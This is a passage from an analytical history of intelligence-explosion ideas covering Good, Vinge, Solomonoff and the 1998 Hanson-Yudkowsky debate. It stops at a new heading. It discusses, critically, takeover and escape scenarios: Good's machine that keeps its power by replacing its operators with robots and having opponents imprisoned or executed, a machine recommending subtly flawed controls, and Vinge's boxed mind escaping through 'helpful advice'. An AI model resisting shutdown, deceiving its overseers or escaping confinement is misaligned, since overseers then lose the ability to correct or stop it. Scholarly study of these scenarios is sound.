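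Cade and Good both started with rival machines and concluded that a single authority would emerge. Good expected the machines to negotiate, while Cade expected the nations to compete until one authority ruled them all. Unlike Good, Cade needed some nation to pull ahead. It would do so because a superior intelligence was making its decisions, but Cade didn't suppose that its machine was improving faster than the others.

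The other work is *Colossus*, a novel by Dennis Feltham Jones. Muehlhauser summarizes it as an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union to develop superintelligent computers, "one of which self-improves enough to take control of the planet". He adds that Cade "argued the same thing", but self-improvement plays no part in the passage from Cade. Muehlhauser also leaves out that Colossus, the American machine, links up with its Soviet counterpart. Good welcomed such a merger as a route to world government, but in the novel it is part of the disaster.

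Nothing in Muehlhauser's timeline indicates that Cade or Jones had read Good. Jones's novel shares its name with Colossus, a wartime codebreaking computer that Good worked on. He was one of seven people who helped design its second version in 1943, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biography *Irving John (Jack) Good*. The shared name isn't evidence that Jones knew of Good's work, because the British government kept the codebreakers' machines secret until 1974, eight years after the novel came out.

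### A machine docile enough to explain its own control

A single world machine makes the question of control more pressing, because no rival machine could oppose it. In 1962 Good relied on the machines being "properly 'motivated'". He considered the objection that machines can't have motives because they don't feel pleasure or pain, and replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The missile example answers the objection well, but it also shows that a machine can pursue an aim very effectively whether or not the aim is sensible.

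Good's 1965 condition was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the paragraph often leave this out. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, on the website organism.earth, ends the sentence just before the condition. Right after the condition, Good added that it was curious how seldom anyone made the point outside science fiction.

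The condition only requires the machine to be cooperative when people first ask how to control it, because its advice could then keep it under control later. This makes the condition less circular than it can seem, since people wouldn't need a machine that they already knew how to keep under control. People can also check many solutions that they couldn't have found themselves, such as a completed crossword.

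However, an uncooperative machine could also answer, and it could recommend controls with a flaw that no human engineer would notice. This might look exactly like honest help. People would need either a reliable way to test the advice or independent evidence about the machine's motives before they asked.

### Why switching off the power may fail

An obvious fallback is to switch the machine off. Good rejected this as too simple in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes at length. He imagined a machine that keeps its power supply by giving advice:

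1. It recommends who should operate it, and recommends paying them well.
2. It selects older men, who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces these operators with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later has them imprisoned or executed if necessary.

The machine can start without weapons if people are in the habit of following its recommendations. The oracle of the 1962 essay would have been well placed to gain that compliance. Good expected it to make political and economic suggestions, and he joked that people would accept them if the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". If its main computers also served as the brains of the robots, replacing the operators with robots would give the machine control of the switch. Under a single world machine, no foreign power would be outside its influence and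 able to intervene.

The story assumes that the machine wants to stay on, and Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, "just as we should with politicians". Voters can remove politicians, but the machine in Good's example has quietly taken away the means of removing it. People would therefore have to start watching its motives early, while they could still act on what they found.

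This was part of his reason for proposing an association to study the matter. He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to start, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerized cooperation between countries. So he still hoped that computers would help rival states cooperate.

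Good wrote that if humans went extinct and machines that weren't conscious replaced them, the result would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero. He thought this was better than the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery and a few in luxury, whose value he considered negative. His reasoning about the power switch doesn't depend on this judgment.

In 1982 Good returned to the idea of asking the machine for help. He wrote that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems, and that it might not be necessary to solve them before designing an ethical machine. An approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them. This has the same weakness as the 1965 condition, because people would have to make the machine honest before it could help with the other problems. The machine might well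 answer honestly without a complete theory of ethics, as an honest accountant can, but Good's 1970 story shows what might happen if it didn't.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

The IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, and he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for the occasion. According to Barrat, nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared people to lemmings.

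The evidence for this change of mind is a few sentences that Barrat quotes from an unpublished note by Good. Good only "suspects" that his earlier sentence was wrong, and he gives one reason without developing it. He had changed his mind about whether an intelligence explosion would be good for people, but he wrote nothing against the argument that machines would design better machines. The note therefore doesn't support Pendleton's recollection that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, if that means he no longer expected one.

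Even that was less of a reversal than Barrat suggests when he calls it a U-turn. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and by 1970 he was describing how a machine might execute its opponents. His view of rival states had clearly changed. In 1962 he had presumed that the American and Russian machines would agree to become one. In 1998 he thought competition between countries would stop people from keeping any control over the machines, which is much closer to Cade's view. He still wrote of "the machines" in the plural, and he didn't say in the passage whether he expected them to merge.

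## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on speed, surprise and the limits of prediction

Good predicted a lot about the world after an intelligence explosion, from overpopulation to useful political advice. Vernor Vinge started from the idea that such predictions might be impossible. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he recalled a 1982 panel where it occurred to him that a human-equivalent intelligence would very soon make things very different. He thought that what followed would be in some sense unknowable, because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

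Vinge turned this into a 900-word column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible, and that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

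Physicists can't say what happens at the center of a black hole, because their equations break down there, but they can calculate how it pulls on the stars around it. If the future is like a black hole in this way, we may be able to predict some aspects of it but not others.

### Faster simulation as a reason for speed

In the 1993 essay, Vinge argued for the speed claim with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change by whether the animals survive. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. For example, a species that moves into a cold region may need thousands of generations to grow thick fur, while a person can picture a coat and sew one in a week. Vinge argued that machines able to simulate outcomes much faster than people do would bring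 a change as radical as the one from lower animals to humans.

He then added Good's feedback. He wrote that there "seems no reason" why this faster progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He gave less support for this step than for the analogy, saying only that he saw no reason against it. He called the result an "exponential runaway", which understates his claim. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but he expected each step to take less time than the last, as in Good's series when *q* is below 1.

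The analogy gives a good reason to think that mental trials are quicker than real ones. It is weaker evidence about how many years the change would take, because people could imagine consequences for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a steam engine. A simulation also needs an accurate model of the world, and somebody has to collect the data for it. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the project in a year and five minutes, which is only about ten times as fast.

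Vinge imagined a much faster change. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity arrived, and he cited a story by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) said a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours. For the ten-year project to finish in that time, experiments could take only about a thousandth of the original ten years.

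### A trigger that surprises the researchers

Vinge expected people to see general signs that the Singularity was coming. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He said that his ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing but took about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

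Vinge thought the event that set off the runaway would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. He imagined one of them protesting: "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters...." For a small adjustment to do so much, a machine's ability would have to jump at some threshold. Vinge didn't argue that it would, but Good had expected something similar when he guessed that an artificial brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size.

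One of Vinge's remarks about hardware suggests a better reason. He thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the human brain. If the hardware was by then a thousand times as powerful as a brain, the first program to match the brain's efficiency could run at a thousand times human speed, or as a thousand copies. A project could go from no working mind to an extraordinary one in a single step. Vinge used the remark only to explain why skeptics would get good press for a while.

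It is possible to make a rough forecast and still be surprised by the trigger. A seismologist may be confident that a large earthquake will strike a city within thirty years without knowing in which week. In 2005 Vinge compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake.

### Three claims about prediction

In his 1993 essay, Vinge conflated three claims about the limits of prediction: that writers could no longer extrapolate, that existing models would fail, and that some future minds would be beyond human understanding. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true without the others.

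Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, he said, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ended in the unknowable. This is credible as testimony about his profession, but a forecaster needs much less detail than a novelist, who has to describe daily life and give characters motives a reader can follow. A demographer in 1900 could have predicted that cities would be far larger in 2000 without being able to write a convincing scene set in one.

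Vinge describes the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His 2001 recollection of the 1982 panel supplies a reason, which is that people would no longer be doing the inventing. A forecast of medical progress based on the number of scientists that universities train each year will be badly wrong once a firm can copy a scientist in a minute, but the same event wouldn't affect a model of the tides. The claim is plausible for models that treat human minds as the only source of new ideas, but Vinge gave no reason to extend it to all the others. In *Technological Singularity*, the slightly changed version that he published in *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) wrote "our old models" instead, which at least leaves room for new ones.

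The claim about minds depends on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman intelligence.

- *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like a person's that runs much faster.
- *Strong superhumanity* is something more than a higher clock speed. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what, but he thought the difference was profound.

Vinge illustrated the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. He ended the essay with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson, that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed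 beyond the scale of our comprehension".

If strongly superhuman minds are to people as people are to dogs, people won't understand them and should expect many predictions about them to fail. Some predictions could still succeed, just as a dog that has no idea what an office is can learn when its owner comes home.

Suppose a laboratory copies a human mind and runs it a million times faster. Most forecasts about the pace of invention would become useless, even though the mind would be as easy to understand as a neighbor. Or suppose strongly superhuman minds develop gradually over ten thousand years. People would never understand the minds that finally emerged, but in most centuries forecasters could update their models in time and novelists could write about their grandchildren.

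### Extinction as one possibility among others

Vinge argued that the future is unknowable, then asked how bad it could be. His answer was "pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and it might not be the scariest. As a comparison, he pointed to the different ways people treat animals. There would still be work for machines of human-level intelligence, such as running the lower functions of larger minds, and these machines might be the closest things left to human beings. Some might do nothing but process signals, and others might be very humanlike but so single-minded that people of 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital.

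Vinge can call extinction possible, and say that something else might be worse, even if nobody can know anything about what will happen. Someone who receives a letter in a script she can't read can still list what it might be, such as a bill, an invitation or a threat, and she knows that a threat would be the worst. To say which is most likely, she needs some clue, such as a bank's logo on the envelope.

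But Vinge also made judgments about what was probable, based on clues from economics, computer networks and the history of life. He wrote that some of the crude physical abuses people inflict on animals were implausible in a posthuman world, that there would be "plenty of niches" for human-level machines, and that strongly superhuman minds would likely be able to communicate at widely varying speeds. He even wrote of "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world", and such guesses are possible only if the future is partly knowable.

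Vinge varied how strongly he claimed that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable. In a 1995 *Wired* article that Elon University excerpts, he said that things were "completely unknowable" beyond it. In 1998 he said only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and in 2005 he wrote that what lay beyond was "less knowable/predictable than before". His reasoning about extinction is consistent with the milder versions but not with the one in *Wired*.

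The unpredictability also doesn't make extinction likely. If people knew nothing about what superhuman minds would do, they would have no more reason to expect extermination than kindness. Vinge bases his fear on the analogy with animals, which is an attempt to predict what those minds would do.

### Four routes and no single AI

Nothing in the 1993 essay requires one AI to overtake the others, or requires the superhuman mind to be an AI at all. Vinge named four ways in which it might arise:

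- engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge counted the variety of routes as a further reason for confidence that the event would occur. But the routes are not fully independent. By his own account, all but the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, so those three would stall together if hardware stopped improving.

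Vinge called improvements to human minds *intelligence amplification*, and thought it "very likely" that this was much easier than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems, so building on human minds ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then making one from nothing. He wrote that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and using local networks to make groups more effective than their members. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest, and wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". The *Whole Earth Review* version leaves this forecast out.

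Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would also be safer, but he couldn't conclude that it was. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be much more benign than an amplified human.

Counting the resulting minds would be difficult. Vinge expected that parts of a self could be copied and merged, and that a mind could grow or shrink to suit the problem. A thousand minds might merge for an afternoon to design a reactor and then separate again. Good had also thought that the number of closely linked machines was a matter of definition, but he imagined a permanent merger, while Vinge expected the boundaries to keep changing. If the whole Internet and its users became a single mind, there would be one dominant system, but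 no project would have beaten its rivals to create it.

Vinge is therefore an early example of someone who expected fast change without expecting it to be concentrated in a single system. In September 1998 he ranked his scenarios in posts to the Extropians' email list, collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), although he called betting on them foolish. He put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, meaning an extremely fast change spread across a great many small systems.

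### Competition and the failure of bans

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

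Vinge's argument that nobody could prevent the Singularity depends on there being many developers. Suppose fifty laboratories could each build the machine, and each has a 5 percent chance of breaking a ban in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks it within the year is 92 percent. If only one laboratory could build the machine, the chance would be 5 percent. A project far ahead of all others could also stop for a few years without losing its lead. So if one project had a commanding lead before the Singularity, Vinge's argument would be much weaker.

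His remark about deadly fear is harder to defend. A government that expected the machine to kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. The argument works better for the smaller steps toward the machine, since each might be profitable and fairly safe, and no government would know which safe step was the last. It also works if some developers think the danger is exaggerated.

Vinge wrote that in the modern world losers "take on the winners' tricks" and join the winners' enterprises. When others copy an advance this way, whoever got it first has only a short lead. Vinge never argued that the competition would end with one winner.

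Vinge thought the Singularity was inevitable, but that people could still influence it by choosing the initial conditions. He compared this to the way small things can set off a large avalanche, and said it might not be clear which action was the right one.

### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge rejected confinement as a fallback if nobody could prevent superhuman machines, calling it "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, who had proposed keeping such machines inside rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely.

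Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over a period of years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. At that ratio, if one of the masters takes a minute to type a question, the prisoner waits almost two years, and five years of planning an escape take less than three minutes of the masters' time. Vinge thought a mind like this would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years.

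The prisoner is only weakly superhuman, so the argument doesn't depend on a kind of intelligence that nobody can describe. But the argument assumes that the keepers act on the prisoner's advice. They locked the mind up to use its answers, and each answer they use gives it a chance to affect the world outside. In the *Whole Earth Review* version, Vinge wrote only that the prisoner could find "a way to escape", without explaining how.

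But time to think can't replace information. The prisoner learns about its keepers only from what they let in, and it can test a theory about them only by sending a message and waiting years for the reaction. A chess player with a thousand years for each move would be very strong, but someone with a thousand years to plan a lie to a stranger would still have to guess what the stranger believes. Vinge also assumed that the prisoner wants to get out. He asked readers to imagine themselves in the house, which gave the prisoner a human wish for freedom that a machine might not have.

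The keepers could also limit themselves to answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs. This would make escape harder and the machine less useful. Vinge considered a similar trade-off for rules built into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous models. By the same reasoning, cautious keepers would lose to rivals who accepted advice without checking it. His case against safe use therefore depends on there being many developers, as his case against bans does, because a single developer with no rivals could check everything without falling behind.

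### What Vinge took from Good

Vinge quoted Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, including the condition that the machine be docile, and most of Good's forecast for the twentieth century. He left out Good's next remark, which organism.earth includes, that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". That remark is probably the part of the 1965 paper closest to Vinge's own view.

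Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". In effect, he denied that the machine would meet Good's condition of being docile. The comparison illustrates that a more intelligent creature doesn't automatically serve a less intelligent one. But rabbits didn't design people or choose what people would want, and engineers can at least try to choose what a machine will want.

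The criticism is fair to the 1965 paper but less fair to Good's work as a whole, because Good wrote about extermination in 1959 and about the power switch in 1970. Vinge's essay cites neither text.

Vinge also credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but couldn't find the source, so he asked readers for help. Following the ordinary golden rule can benefit a person because others may return the favor. A rabbit can't return the favor of being spared, and a person may have nothing to offer a superhuman mind, so Vinge found the benefit of Good's rule hard to explain. He thought that if people managed to follow it anyway, this might be some evidence that such kindness was plausible elsewhere in the universe.

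### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised "if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He therefore accepted that the timing was unpredictable only on a small scale, since he thought people could foresee which decades it might happen in but perhaps not the exact day.

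Vinge based his forecast window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

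If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows by a factor of a thousand in 15 years and by a factor of ten billion in about 50. Even a very large gap between computers and the brain would therefore only postpone parity from about 2007 to about 2042, if the trend continued. Vinge thought it might not continue if the brain was that powerful. In that case, people might never see a Singularity. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of improving it. There would be some very powerful machines and perhaps a golden age, but nothing would ever wake up, and progress would end. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a similar future in 1969.

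Vinge expected the same outcome if either of two critics of AI was right. The mathematician Roger Penrose argued that human thought involves something no computer can do, and the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Penrose's objection is a bigger problem for the speed claim, because if he is right, computers may never match the best human designers. Even if Searle is right, a program might still design excellent computers without understanding anything, and Good's feedback requires only the designs.

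In 2005 Vinge listed new symptoms of a failure to reach the Singularity: large software projects collapse, demand for hardware falls behind Moore's law, and software isn't good enough to support radical hardware research. He suggested that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to what software could do, so exponential improvement in hardware would bring only linear gains. He had offered the same rule in 1998 but said he wasn't claiming it was true. By 2005 he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely non-catastrophic future.

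## Fast growth with many machines in Solomonoff's 1985 model and Hanson's 1998 criticism of Vinge

Vinge thought fast change would probably spread across many small systems, but he never calculated how fast a large population of machines would grow. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of how machines learn from data, had published such a calculation eight years before Vinge's essay. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a series of milestones for AI and wrote two equations for the final stage.

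### Solomonoff's growing community of machines

Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take 1 to 50 years, and much more likely 2 to 25. Within another five or ten years, he expected machines that could usefully work on improving themselves and machines that could read almost any English text. A few years later, a machine would solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science.

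In Solomonoff's account, self-improvement therefore starts before human-level ability, but the runaway comes from the number of machines rather than from self-improvement alone. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost little, because engineers could copy the contents of its memory. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative people drove progress in computer science. Ten thousand copies of the machine would roughly match them and would take about ten years to build.

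In his equations, *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and the human community alone has size 1. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on machines.

1. d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows faster when people spend more or computing is cheaper.
2. d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. A larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate.

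Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years, so he set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

Once *c* is large, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to *c*², so each doubling takes about half as long as the last. This matches the series with *q* = 0.5 in the discussion of Good. The size of the community becomes infinite after a finite time, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

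He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year, *R* would be 0.1, and the equations give these results:

| Size of community | Years from start | Time for computing costs to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
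| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks |
| infinite | 11.0 | none |

In Solomonoff's model, the time to the infinity point changes proportionally much less than the budget. He calculated that the point would come after 4.6 years with ten times the budget and after 21.5 years with a tenth of it.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity in his model. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and that the weak assumption here was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Engineers had managed this so far only by inventing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

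That is a lot to expect of equations that Solomonoff knew would fail near the infinity point. The community reaches 100 times its original size only six weeks before that point, when the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks. Chip makers could hardly build new factories that fast. If the equations failed when the community was ten times its original size, there would have been almost ten years of rapid growth, but the next tenfold increase might take much longer.

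Even if everything went as Solomonoff expected, it would take about two decades to get from the first machine of human ability to a community a hundred times as productive as the human one. Vinge's hard takeoff might take only days.

### Prediction and size in Solomonoff's paper

Solomonoff compared the effect on society to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to rockets and large computers, in one year. But he expected intelligent machines to predict the results of social decisions much better than anyone could in 1985, because they would have better models and more computing power. He thought they could also explain new technologies to people, who would be foolish to use any they couldn't understand.

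He did see limits on prediction that more intelligence wouldn't remove. Publishing a forecast can change what happens, so there might be no correct public forecast, or several. For example, a forecast that many people would be hurt and a forecast that nobody would be hurt might each come true if published. Someone would then have to choose between them on ethical grounds.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that he had probably overestimated how much hardware it would take to match the computer science community. Like Good, he thought that relying on speech limits human scientists, whereas all parts of a large machine could share detailed information. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to be much more than *n* times as productive.

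Suppose a machine with the capacity of a hundred brains does as much research as a thousand separate brain-sized machines. A hundred laboratories with one brain-sized machine each would then gain a lot by pooling their hardware into one large machine, much as Good expected. But every government or company that can afford a large machine would have the same reason to build one, so this doesn't imply that only one of them will have one. Solomonoff didn't discuss rival projects or whether one would get ahead of the others.

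### Whether smarter minds are unknowable

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's ideas in similar detail. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join a discussion on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September.

In one of the posts Hanson selected from the discussion, Hal Finney questioned the comparison of people with insects. Insects can't understand human society, but they don't understand anything else either. Finney thought the fair question was whether an insect's simple model of the world works when people are part of it, and it often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have prospered among people. People might likewise predict some of what posthumans will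 do without understanding their thoughts.

However, the insects' instincts evolved over a very long time, as those with worse instincts died. People facing a new kind of mind might not get many attempts, and Finney's examples don't include the species that humans wiped out.

Hanson thought Vinge had mostly given up the strong form of the claim. Hanson (1998) wrote on 7 September, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". Hanson had little objection to Vinge's milder claim that progress would become harder to understand.

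Michael Lorrey suggested on 16 September that the Singularity was more like a horizon, which people never reach because their own intelligence and imagination grow as they approach it. Vinge replied on 19 September that someone who became more than human might indeed see it that way. But he gave two reasons for keeping his own word:

- The change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. "Horizon" suggested earlier technological changes, to which people could adapt.
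- A horizon also suggests that the traveler remains the same person. Vinge compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, where it seems odd to say that someone has merely improved the embryo. He also thought that distributed computer systems, whose parts keep changing, would do strange things to the idea of a lasting self.

In the reply, unpredictability depends on who is predicting. Lorrey's horizon keeps receding only for people who improve along with the technology. If AI improves and people don't, people are in the position Vinge described.

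### Whether greater intelligence must bring faster growth

Once Hanson had set unknowability aside, he considered timing the central issue. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that superhuman AI might transform the world within a billion years, but Vinge expected it to happen within a few. Hanson took Vinge's analogy between evolution and simulation to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and made two objections:

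1. Progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years until about 1900, although human brains ran no faster.
2. Computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but progress hardly sped up.

Finney replied the same day that there might be a threshold below which simulations make little difference, and that computers might still be too weak to matter. If machines used problem-solving methods as good as people's, and had thousands or millions of times humanity's computing power, the ability to solve problems might increase by a similar factor.

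Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, and kept growing at its current rate, it would double only about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. He added that inventors had always produced more ideas than society could put into practice.

Finney's threshold is a good answer to the second objection, since a technology can improve for decades before it affects the whole economy. But we can't infer from it how fast growth would be above the threshold. The first objection shows that faster brains aren't necessary for faster progress, but not whether they would be sufficient.

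Damien Sullivan argued on 13 September that superhuman intelligence already existed in the form of companies, since no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747. He thought links between brains would transform individual lives but change much less above the human level. In his example, the future becomes unimaginable without fast growth. People might even dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest increase in national output.

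In his reply of 16 September, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be less understandable than past advances. He left everything else open, including the speed. He thought AI had a high chance of causing a hard takeoff, but that intelligence amplification might develop slowly before becoming explosive. He expected a "very gentle" transition if people and machines gradually grew into a single global organism, an idea known as Metaman. The second item on his list of likely outcomes was that there would be no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity.

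"O.K. Uncle," Hanson wrote back. He had wanted to focus the debate on a specific theory, but Vinge's concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". It didn't include Vinge's views about speed, and Hanson complained that Vinge wouldn't defend them. That complaint was a little harsh, because Vinge had given the analogy with simulation as his reason for them. But neither of Vinge's September posts answered Hanson's two objections. By leaving speed out of his definition, Vinge made it clear that someone could accept his Singularity and reject the speed claim.

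### Yudkowsky's defence of explosive growth

Yudkowsky agreed that Vinge's idea was too vague to debate as it stood. In a message that Hanson quoted on 11 September, Yudkowsky wrote that the idea needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". On 17 September, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth, which Hanson defined as sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy.

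The next day Hanson criticized a passage from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, which he called the closest he had seen to a coherent argument. In the passage, computers as capable as human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months for the next. The doubling times keep halving, so computing power becomes infinite after four years.

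Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast hardware improved. If it was all of humanity's, hardware's doubling time should have shortened as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time hadn't shortened to match. If it was the thinking of hardware researchers, doubling times should have shortened as the number of researchers grew, and he doubted that they had. He didn't expect twice as many researchers next year to halve the doubling time.

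The same criticism applies to Solomonoff's second equation. In the chip research that Thorstad cites, an eighteenfold rise in effort only kept Moore's law going. According to the equation, that rise should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

However, the corrected equation still has an infinity point. The chip figures imply that each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the last. If the same is true in Solomonoff's model, with *R* at 0.1, the infinity point comes after about 14.5 years instead of 11, because his machines multiply faster than the difficulty grows. Hanson's evidence is therefore stronger against the rule that twice as many researchers halve the doubling time than against explosive growth in general.

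Yudkowsky answered on 18 September that the passage was an illustration, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified extending the old doubling time forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. But he considered the scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself.

His main argument was that once technology can improve intelligence, progress no longer follows the human curve. The rate then depends on how much progress has already happened, and he wrote that such positive feedback vastly speeds things up and tends to push them to extremes. He also thought that anyone who accepted that the world would become unrecognizable in a million or a billion years was just choosing a speed that felt comfortable.

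The challenge is effective against someone who rejects long time scales out of habit, but Hanson had given reasons for his doubts. Positive feedback can also be slow. Savings that earn compound interest at 2 percent a year take 35 years to double. Sullivan argued the same day that this kind of feedback loop was already running, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He saw no reason why the next step should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

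Yudkowsky also relied on his own judgment as a programmer. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". He admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of the fast manufacturing this required and relied on Drexler for it. His forecast is weaker evidence than his confidence suggests, because the short final stage depends on manufacturing, which he knew less well than programming.

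In a parody of the King James Bible that he posted the same day, Yudkowsky suggested that nobody was persuading anyone because each of them trusted his own field above the others. Vinge, a mathematician, saw a breakdown of models, Hanson saw an economic revolution that would be rapid but knowable, and Yudkowsky saw the power of intelligence.

### Hanson's model of an economy full of machines

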